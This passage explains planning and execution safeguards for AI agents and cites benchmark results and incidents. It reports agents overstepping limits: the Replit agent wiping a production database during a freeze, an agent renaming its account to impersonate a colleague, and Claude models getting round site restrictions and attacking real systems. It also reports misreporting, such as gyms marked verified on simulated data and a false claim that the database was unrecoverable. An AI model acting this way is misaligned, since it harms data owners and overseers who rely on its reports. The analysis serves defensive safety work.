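The first part contains 1,000 single actions, half of them dangerous in context, such as wiping a hot stove burner. The second part contains 243 household tasks that average about 21 steps, in scenes with around 96 objects and 12 hazards. To microwave a slice of potato, for example, the robot may have to take a metal spoon out of the microwave, choose a potato that hasn't expired, and use a clean plate. Afterwards it has to switch everything off and close the cupboards. A simulator checks for hazards during the task and again at the end.

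Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of the dangerous single actions. But when the prompt gave no safety advice, it completed only 35.8% of the long tasks safely.

Some drop is inevitable, because a single missed hazard makes the whole plan unsafe. If a model handled each of 12 hazards correctly with a probability of 99.2%, independently of the others, it would avoid all of them 0.992¹² = 91% of the time. The same calculation for four models gives a rough benchmark for their actual results:

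| Model | Dangerous actions recognised | Predicted plans with no hazard | Actual, no safety advice | Actual, with advice and self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 97.4% | 73% | 30% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 64% | 31% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 91% | 37% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 36% | 28% | 51% |

Without advice, the first three models did far worse than the calculation predicts. They could recognise most hazards when asked about them, but often failed to use that knowledge when asked only for a plan. With advice and self-reflection, their results came close to or exceeded the prediction. Many of the remaining failures may therefore simply reflect the number of hazards. The prediction is crude, since a robot can also avoid a hazard by luck, such as by picking a clean plate.

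The advice consisted of general guidelines that summarised the benchmark's hazards, and example plans that dealt with hazards correctly. For self-reflection, the model looked for hazards in its own plan and revised it before the simulator ran it. Each cell below gives the share of tasks completed, then the share completed safely:

| Prompt | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
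| no safety advice | 83.1% / 25.1% | 82.3% / 25.9% | 93.4% / 35.8% |
| guidelines | 82.3% / 43.2% | 83.5% / 44.9% | 93.0% / 67.5% |
| guidelines and examples | 79.8% / 53.1% | 82.3% / 53.5% | 93.8% / 76.1% |
| the same, with self-reflection | 60.9% / 48.1% | 78.6% / 63.8% | 90.1% / 78.2% |

Gemini achieved its best completion rate, 93.8%, and its best safe completion rate, 78.2%, with different prompts. Guidelines improved safety in these three models with almost no drop in completion, but they barely helped the smaller open models. Self-reflection reduced completion more. It helped Claude considerably, but GPT-5-mini's revisions broke so many plans that it completed fewer tasks safely than before.

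Some of the hazards, such as an open cupboard, are minor. With self-reflection, 62% of Gemini's unsafe tasks were unsafe because of the state it left the kitchen in. But GPT-5-mini and Claude still triggered roughly 15% of the high-severity hazards, which include running a microwave with a sponge inside.

### A fair comparison with classical planners

A classical planner would get every DESPITE task right if it received the version with the danger effects and had enough time to search. That wouldn't show that it recognises danger better than GPT-5, because GPT-5 never received those effects. Given the basic version of the knife task, a planner that looks for the shortest plan always puts the knife on the table. The fact "child near table" doesn't affect the plan, because no precondition, effect or goal includes it.

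Language models have the opposite weakness, because they can break rules even when the prompt states them. *SAFEMIND* (2025) used pictures of scenes to test models on both stated rules and unstated dangers. When the instruction included an explicit rule, such as pouring in the oil within two steps of turning on the stove, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o obeyed it about 90% of the time. When the danger appeared only in the picture, such as a cat inside a microwave that the robot had to turn on, they avoided it only 19% to 24% of the time. These models are old, and another language model judged most of the results, but judging errors probably don't explain such a large gap.

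| | Someone states the harm | Nobody states the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Classical planner | always avoids it | avoids it only by chance |
| Language model | usually avoids it | sometimes avoids it |

It therefore makes sense to have a language model suggest possible harms, a person review the list, and a planner or validator enforce it. The review matters because a language model may identify a harm but describe it incorrectly, just as it often writes wrong preconditions, and a misstated harm can be as dangerous as one left off the list.

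### Hard constraints

A *hard constraint* is a rule that every acceptable plan must obey. PDDL3, a 2006 extension of PDDL, can state rules about the whole course of a plan, such as that a fact must always hold or that one event must come before another. For the database migration, this constraint requires the check to succeed before server A becomes empty:

```
(:constraints
  (sometime-before (empty A) (checked B)))
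```

The constraint rejects ⟨copy, erase⟩ even if the erase action lacks its precondition. It also applies to any other action that empties A, such as reformatting the disk, whereas a precondition restricts only its own action. But someone still has to think of the constraint, just as they would the precondition.

The simplest hard constraint is a condition that must never become true. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) presents planning techniques for this case. The planner learns during the search which states inevitably lead to the forbidden condition, so it can abandon them early. For example, if a robot has entered a corridor whose only exit is a forbidden room, the planner doesn't need to work out its route along the corridor.

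Constraints need testing too, because a constraint that every plan already satisfies rules nothing out. Xu and colleagues kept a constraint in their training data only if it invalidated the original plan but left another valid one. In one task, a robot has to tighten two nuts, and the constraint reverses the order used in the original plan.

Training on such tasks helped language models obey constraints, but the trained models, which had 4 billion to 14 billion parameters, produced successful plans for only 70.5% to 76.0% of the tasks, so their plans still needed a verifier.

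A hard constraint can also rule out every plan. If the robot must not leave the knife within the child's reach and there is no drawer to put it in, the planner will report that no plan exists. This is often the right result, because the agent can then ask for help. It is less useful when the forbidden harm is trivial, such as leaving a cupboard open for a minute.

### Penalties for side effects

A *side effect* is a change that the goal didn't ask for. With penalties for side effects, a planner can accept some but prefers plans that cause fewer, so people don't have to list every harm in advance. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do this with an ordinary planner that minimises cost.

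One method counts side effects in an extra stage after the plan reaches its goal. For each fact that isn't part of the goal, the planner must take one of two extra actions. The first adds no penalty but can run only if the fact is the same as at the start. The second adds one penalty point and can run only if the fact has changed. The plan with the lowest total penalty therefore has the fewest side effects.

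Unfortunately, counting changes can reward destruction. Suppose server A also holds the unpaid invoices, the domain model includes them, and the agent can copy them to B:

| Plan | Changes that the goal didn't ask for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| move the customer data, then erase A | customer data gone from A, B checked, invoices gone from A | 3 |
| copy the invoices too, then erase A | the same three, and invoices now on B | 4 |

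The planner chooses the plan that destroys the invoices because saving them changes one more fact. The method also adds a penalty point for "B checked". If erase had no precondition, this penalty would also favor skipping the check.

Giving more weight to important facts would help. Klassen and colleagues also propose a better measure, which is whether other people or robots can still reach their own goals afterwards. The accounting department can collect payments if the invoices are on B, but not if they are gone. A planner that is also given the department's goal will save the invoices.

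In one of the researchers' test problems, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it crosses, which blocks a beaver and a raccoon from places they may want to reach. The truck can clean up to three squares. An ordinary plan changed 17 facts and blocked all three of the animals' possible goals. A plan that minimised the number of changes changed only 13 facts but still blocked all three goals. A plan that minimised the number of blocked goals blocked only one.

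Planning to avoid side effects generally took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning across all 12 test problems. In the truck problem, planning time rose from 0.5 seconds to 38 seconds. The planner also needs a list of the goals that others might have, and it considers only what they can do after the plan has finished, so a delivery robot that blocks a fire exit for ten minutes and then leaves would incur no penalty.

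Neither measure can count a change to anything the domain model omits. If the model doesn't include the invoices, erasing them adds no penalty. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, consider incomplete models inevitable because of practical limits on modelling the real world.

### Independent checks of the plan

A separate checker can help with gaps in the planner's model only if it has different information. It needs its own list of harms, preferably from people who didn't write the planner's model. For the migration, the accounting department might add the invoices that the database team forgot.

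A second language model could look for harms that nobody has listed, but it might raise too many false alarms. In CAPSafe, Gemini 3 Pro accepted only 77.3% of the safe actions. At that rate, if it reviewed a harmless 21-step plan one step at a time, it would accept every step less than 1% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because the benchmark's safe actions closely resemble dangerous ones and most steps in a plan don't. Still, it seems wiser to have the reviewer concentrate on steps that are hard to undo and have a person settle doubtful cases.

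Software can also prove that a plan follows a set of written rules. In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) had language models write branching plans for customer service tasks. One airline rule required the agent to confirm, before cancelling a booking, that the customer hadn't taken any of its flights. An automated verifier checks every path through the plan before the agent uses any tools. If any path skips the confirmation, the verifier rejects the plan and the model has to repair it.

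Checking the plans made surprisingly little difference on its own. The table shows the number of rule violations over 50 airline tasks:

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| plan without a check | 13 | 27 |
| plan with a check | 10 | 24 |
| checked plan built from pre-checked parts | 12 | 22 |
| the same, with a check before every tool call | 0 | 0 |

Few of the remaining violations can have come from plans that failed the check, because 65 of GPT-5.4-mini's 68 plans with pre-checked parts passed in a separate analysis. The more likely cause is that the agent didn't follow its plan, since it was free to choose other actions. A proof about a plan doesn't cover actions outside that plan, so the system also needed to check each call during execution.

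The zeros are less impressive than they look, because the system blocks any call that breaks the rules the researchers used to count violations. Language models drafted the rules, and people spent a few hours per domain checking them. The researchers corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. A company that uses such a system might discover a missing rule only after an agent does something harmful that the existing rules allow.

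## Running the plan, noticing errors and replanning

A plan that has passed every check still depends on predictions about what each action will do, so the agent has to compare those predictions with what happens as the plan runs. Planning researchers call this *execution monitoring*.

### The execution loop

For each action in the plan, the agent does the following:

1. Look at the real system to see whether the action's preconditions hold. If they don't, go to step 4.
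2. Run the action.
3. Look again, and compare the result with the expected effects. If they match, go on to the next action.
4. If they don't match, correct the recorded state, then repair the plan, replan or stop.

*Repairing* means changing a small part of the plan, for example by repeating a step. *Replanning* means working out a new plan from the current state. *Stopping* means leaving the system as it is and telling a person.

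Suppose server B's disk is too small for the database, and the copy command breaks off near the end without reporting an error:

| Action | Expected effect | What the agent finds | What it does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| copy | data on B | a database on B | continues |
| check | B checked | 40,000 orders missing from B | repairs the plan by copying again |
| copy | data on B | a database on B | continues |
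| check | B checked | the same orders missing, and B's disk full | replans: ⟨enlarge disk, copy, check, erase⟩ |
| enlarge disk | space on B | permission denied | stops and tells an administrator |

The migration has failed, but server A still has all the data.

Correcting the recorded state is easy to get wrong. After the first failed check, the agent has to remove "data on B" from its recorded state and not add "B checked". If it keeps "data on B", the shortest plan from that state is ⟨check, erase⟩, so it will keep repeating the check and never make a new copy.

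Execution monitoring goes back to Shakey, the robot for which Nilsson and Fikes developed STRIPS. In 1972, Fikes, Peter Hart and Nilsson described a program called PLANEX that carried out Shakey's plans. For each point in a plan, it stored the facts that the rest of the plan needed in order to work. Goal regression, described earlier, gives these facts for the migration:

| Facts that hold | What to do |
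|---|---|
| data on B, A empty | nothing, because this is the goal |
| data on B, B checked | erase |
| data on A, data on B | check |
| data on A | copy |

PLANEX looked for the latest point in the plan whose required facts all held, and continued from there. If a copy is damaged, only the last row holds, so the agent copies again. If an administrator has already copied and checked the data, the agent goes straight to the erase step. When no row holds, the agent needs a new plan.

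### When to replan

A classical planner that solves a task in a fraction of a second can replan after every action. Replanning with a language model requires a new call each time, and the call has to include the growing record of what has happened.

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that choose one tool call at a time with agents that write a full plan and revise it only when a call fails. This is the comparison mentioned earlier from the survey by Chen and colleagues. Both kinds of agent had the same tools, instructions and worked examples, and each agent could make up to 30 calls.

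The tasks were questions that the agent could answer by looking things up in a structured database or in Wikipedia, such as whether Google has more employees than Instagram's parent company. The researchers used five sets of questions and four language models, which makes 20 comparisons. In 17 of them, the two kinds of agent were within four percentage points of each other. The table includes two typical results and the largest gap in each direction:

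| Questions and model | Replan on failure | Choose each step | Input tokens when choosing each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro, GPT-5-mini | 90.1% | 91.2% | 4.6 times as many |
| GrailQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.5% | 72.6% | 2.0 times as many |
| GraphQ, Gemini 3 Flash | 74.9% | 57.7% | 3.5 times as many |
| combined HotpotQA, Qwen3-235B | 51.7% | 61.5% | 1.4 times as many |

Gemini did badly when choosing one step at a time, partly because it got stuck. On the combined HotpotQA questions, it repeated an identical call in 45.5% of tasks, compared with 5.9% when it planned ahead. Otani and colleagues suggest that writing out all the remaining steps makes a model reconsider its approach, whereas choosing only the next step makes it more likely to try the same thing again.

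Planning ahead is therefore a sensible default for looking things up, but these results don't carry over directly to a migration. A mistaken search wastes a few tokens and changes nothing. The agents also replanned only when a tool returned no valid result. In the migration, "40,000 orders missing" is a valid result for the check command, so an agent that followed this rule would continue and erase server A.

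Separating monitoring from replanning is better than relying on the language model to notice errors. An ordinary program can compare the result of every action with its expected effects, using very little computation, and call the model only when they differ. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which agents flagged 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of results that were wrong but plausible.

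Some work, such as writing a report, has no expected effects that a program can check. An agent can then compare the finished product with the original request and add what is missing. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 104 everyday tasks. Adding a final check raised the average score from 77.1% to 80.4% and the average time from 27.6 to 29.7 minutes. Splitting the work into subtasks instead gave the same score but took 38.1 minutes, and doing both gave 82.1% in 53.6 minutes.

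When the system used only the final check, it made repairs in about 4% of tasks, or around four tasks. The number of tasks that scored zero fell from nine to two, and four repairs can't account for all seven, so part of the improvement was probably chance. A final check also comes too late for a migration, because the agent has already erased the data by then.

### Evidence that agents didn't use

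Wang, Wen and colleagues examined where errors begin and whether agents could have noticed them. They studied 95 failed runs of systems in which several language-model agents work together, mostly on questions that require searching the web or writing code. For each run, they recorded the earliest error that led to the failure and any later evidence that it was wrong.

In the 88 runs from the larger of two collections, the median error came early, 18% of the way through. About two fifths of all the errors were bad decisions by agents that had adequate information, and about a quarter were fabrications, such as a search result the agent had never looked up.

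In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, an agent assigned to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Agents replanned, retried or otherwise responded to the error in 34 runs, but never fully removed it. Usually, the agent changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief, like the migration agent that repeats the check because it still believes the data is on B.

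These figures don't show how often agents ignore evidence in general, because the sample contains only failed runs. A run in which the agent noticed and corrected its mistake would probably have succeeded and been left out, so it is unsurprising that none of the corrections in the sample worked. A fairer test would include successful runs of the same tasks.

A language model, Claude, also did the annotation. The researchers have not yet measured how well it agrees with people, but they compared its answers with existing human labels for the 88 runs and found the two within one step of each other in 59% of cases. The labels need not match exactly, because the human ones mark the decisive mistake, while Claude's were meant to mark the earliest.

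Going back to an earlier state often wouldn't have helped. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to the moment before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated the mistake. They estimated that an independent reviewer that read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of runs, but they didn't rerun any tasks to test this.

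A calculation in the paper shows how much recovery matters. Suppose an agent has a 3% chance of making an error at each step, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming irreversible. Without recovery, the agent has about a 10% chance of getting through 100 steps without an irreversible error. If it also has a 25% chance per step of correcting an existing error, that rises to about 60%.

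### The renamed account

Wang, Wen and colleagues also describe a run from outside their sample. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then download the code and start a server. The run went as follows:

1. The agent logged in to the company chat as an administrator.
2. It opened the page for managing users and renamed its own account "Alex Turner".
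3. It sent its question to a different colleague, but addressed the message to Alex.
4. It waited for Alex to reply.
5. It reported that it was still waiting for another 81 turns, until the run ended.

The whole run took 22 minutes. The agent downloaded nothing, and the account kept its new name.

Renaming an account was a bad plan for finding a colleague, and it was outside the agent's authority. The agent then wrongly concluded that Alex had received the question, and it had no rule for when to stop waiting.

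The execution loop would have caught the wrong belief at step 3. The expected effect of asking Alex is a message in the conversation with Alex, and a program could have found that there was none. Preventing the renaming would have required a limit on which actions the agent could take. Restoring the agent's memory afterwards would not have changed the account's name back.

### Seven kinds of failure

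Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) sorted failures into seven categories in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. They collected over 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. A language model labelled the failed runs, and its labels agreed well with a human annotator's on 40 of them (kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement expected by chance).

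| Category | Example from the paper |
|---|---|
| **During the run: 72.5% of failures** | |
| environment | someone renames a table's columns, and the agent keeps using the old names |
| instruction | the agent has to list "churned users" and invents its own definition |
| planning | the agent deletes the backup before it has finished moving the data |
| accumulated errors | an early table wrongly includes deleted records, and every later analysis uses it |
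| **In the agent's design: 27.5% of failures** | |
| memory limits | the agent retrieves only part of the description of a large database |
| forgetting | the agent proposes a change to the payments tables after an instruction never to touch them |
| false assumptions | the agent assumes that every table records when each row was created |

The categories are more informative than the two percentages, because one run can involve several kinds of failure and the line between the groups is debatable. A false assumption, for example, occurs during the run just as a misread instruction does.

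The categories need different remedies. Looking at the database again before each action would reveal the renamed columns, and a validator can catch the planning mistake in advance. Neither would help with forgetting, because in that example the instruction was still in the text available to the agent, and the agent didn't follow it. A program that blocks every change to the payments tables would help, since it doesn't depend on the agent's attention.

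### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze, forbidding the agent to change anything without his permission. The agent then ran a command that wiped the app's production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

In messages that Lemkin published, the agent wrote that it had acted without permission and had panicked when its queries returned no data. It also told him that he couldn't restore the database, but he tried and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. He announced that Replit would separate development databases from production ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

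The freeze prohibited the command, so the agent clearly disregarded a limit, but it is less clear why. It may have believed that the database was already empty and the command therefore harmless. It may have planned badly, choosing the command without working out what it would delete. Or the freeze may have had too little influence on its choice, as with the instruction about the payments tables.

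The agent's explanation doesn't establish the cause. A language model can give a plausible but incorrect account of its behaviour, and this agent was wrong about whether the data was recoverable. A full log of what it had read and written before the command would be better evidence. Whatever the cause, the command succeeded only because the agent had access to the production database.

### Claude's unintended actions

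Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports four kinds of behaviour by Claude on real systems, including some US government websites. The company found minimal real-world impact. It left out the names of the organisations and many details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so any diagnosis has to be tentative:

| What Claude did | Likely fault | What remains unclear |
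|---|---|---|
| got round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee | disregarded limit | whether it treated the restriction as a rule or as a technical fault |
| used link-shortening services to get round limits in its tool for fetching web pages | disregarded limit | whether anyone had told it why the limits existed |
| used a software flaw to run commands on a server | disregarded limit or wrong belief | whether it thought that the server was part of a test |
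| submitted a sensitive form on a real website | bad plan or wrong belief | whether it expected the form to have real consequences |

The workarounds look like replanning applied to the wrong kind of obstacle. When a web page fails to load, a good agent looks for another way to get the information. If the page is unavailable because the agent hasn't paid for it, the same behaviour gets around a restriction. A planner can't separate these cases unless its model distinguishes failed actions from prohibited ones.

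One way to test for a wrong belief is to correct it and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic did this in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four earlier and more serious incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error connected the models to the real internet.

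The wrong belief, which the testers had supplied, can't be the whole explanation in at least one case. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic also notes that the models kept to the exercises they had been given, and in some cases tried to stop.

These incidents were hard to find afterwards. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four. It missed the other, from January 2026, because it had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access.

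### Undoing and repeating actions

An agent can delete a bad copy and make another, but it can't take back an email, and repeating a payment may send the money twice. If the connection drops just after the agent sends a payment, the payment may have gone through even though the agent receives no confirmation. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a benchmark in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials.

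Before retrying, the agent should check with the payment service whether the payment exists. An *idempotency key*, a unique label on each request, also helps by letting the service detect and ignore repeats. In another cited benchmark, adding these keys to every request that changed something cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. The software around the language model should supply the key, because the model may word its second request differently.

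*Rollback* returns a system to a saved state, but it restores only what that state covers. If a company restores an agent to a point before it sent a payment, the payment is not reversed, and the agent may send it again because it no longer has a record of the first one. The company therefore has to keep a log of external actions that survives the rollback. Sometimes the agent can *compensate* for an action instead, for example by requesting a refund, but it cannot compensate for erasing the only copy of a database.

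### Safeguards for irreversible actions

The simplest safeguard is to make the action reversible. For the migration, the company can keep a backup of server A that the agent can't delete, and test beforehand that it can restore the data from it. It can also put off the erasure:

1. Make A read-only, so that no new orders arrive there.
2. Copy the data to B and check it.
3. Disconnect A, but leave its data in place for a month.
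4. Erase A.

Step 1 causes some downtime but prevents the loss of orders that arrive between the check and the erasure. Step 3 is a trial run. If the accounting department still needs the unpaid invoices on A, it will notice that they are missing, and someone can reconnect the server. The month of waiting requires only storage.

An agent can also do a trial run on a separate copy of the system, or use a command that lists what it would delete without deleting it. Running on a copy is safe only if the network isolates that copy. Anthropic's security tests show that relying on a description of the setup is dangerous.

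Narrow permissions limit the damage when other safeguards fail. The migration agent needs permission to read A and write to B, but not to erase A. A separate program can erase A after confirming that B holds a complete copy. Replit's separation of development and production databases follows the same principle. The agent in the simulated company probably couldn't have opened the user administration page with an ordinary chat account.

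A person can approve the few actions that remain irreversible. The request should contain the exact command, the server it affects and the result of the check, and the approval should expire if any of these change. Otherwise, the person may approve erasing one server and the agent may erase another. How much approval helps also depends on how carefully the person checks the request. In a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, also cited by Wang, Wen and colleagues, participants felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible error. Asking people to approve every step would probably make this worse.

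Finally, an agent should stop when it meets a restriction. If it may not erase A, it shouldn't reformat the disk or look for an administrator's password instead. Instructing the agent to stop helps, but enforcing the restriction with a program outside the agent is more reliable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October findings.

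The agent can stop the migration at any point before the erasure without losing data, which is a good reason to put irreversible steps last. If the agent does stop, the system must report it. Wang, Wen and colleagues scanned one set of 58 failed runs. In 26 of them, a content filter shut down the coordinating agent, and in 25 of those 26 the surrounding software then issued a "final answer" that no agent had written. If a migration system did the same, the company might erase server A because it had received a false report of success.
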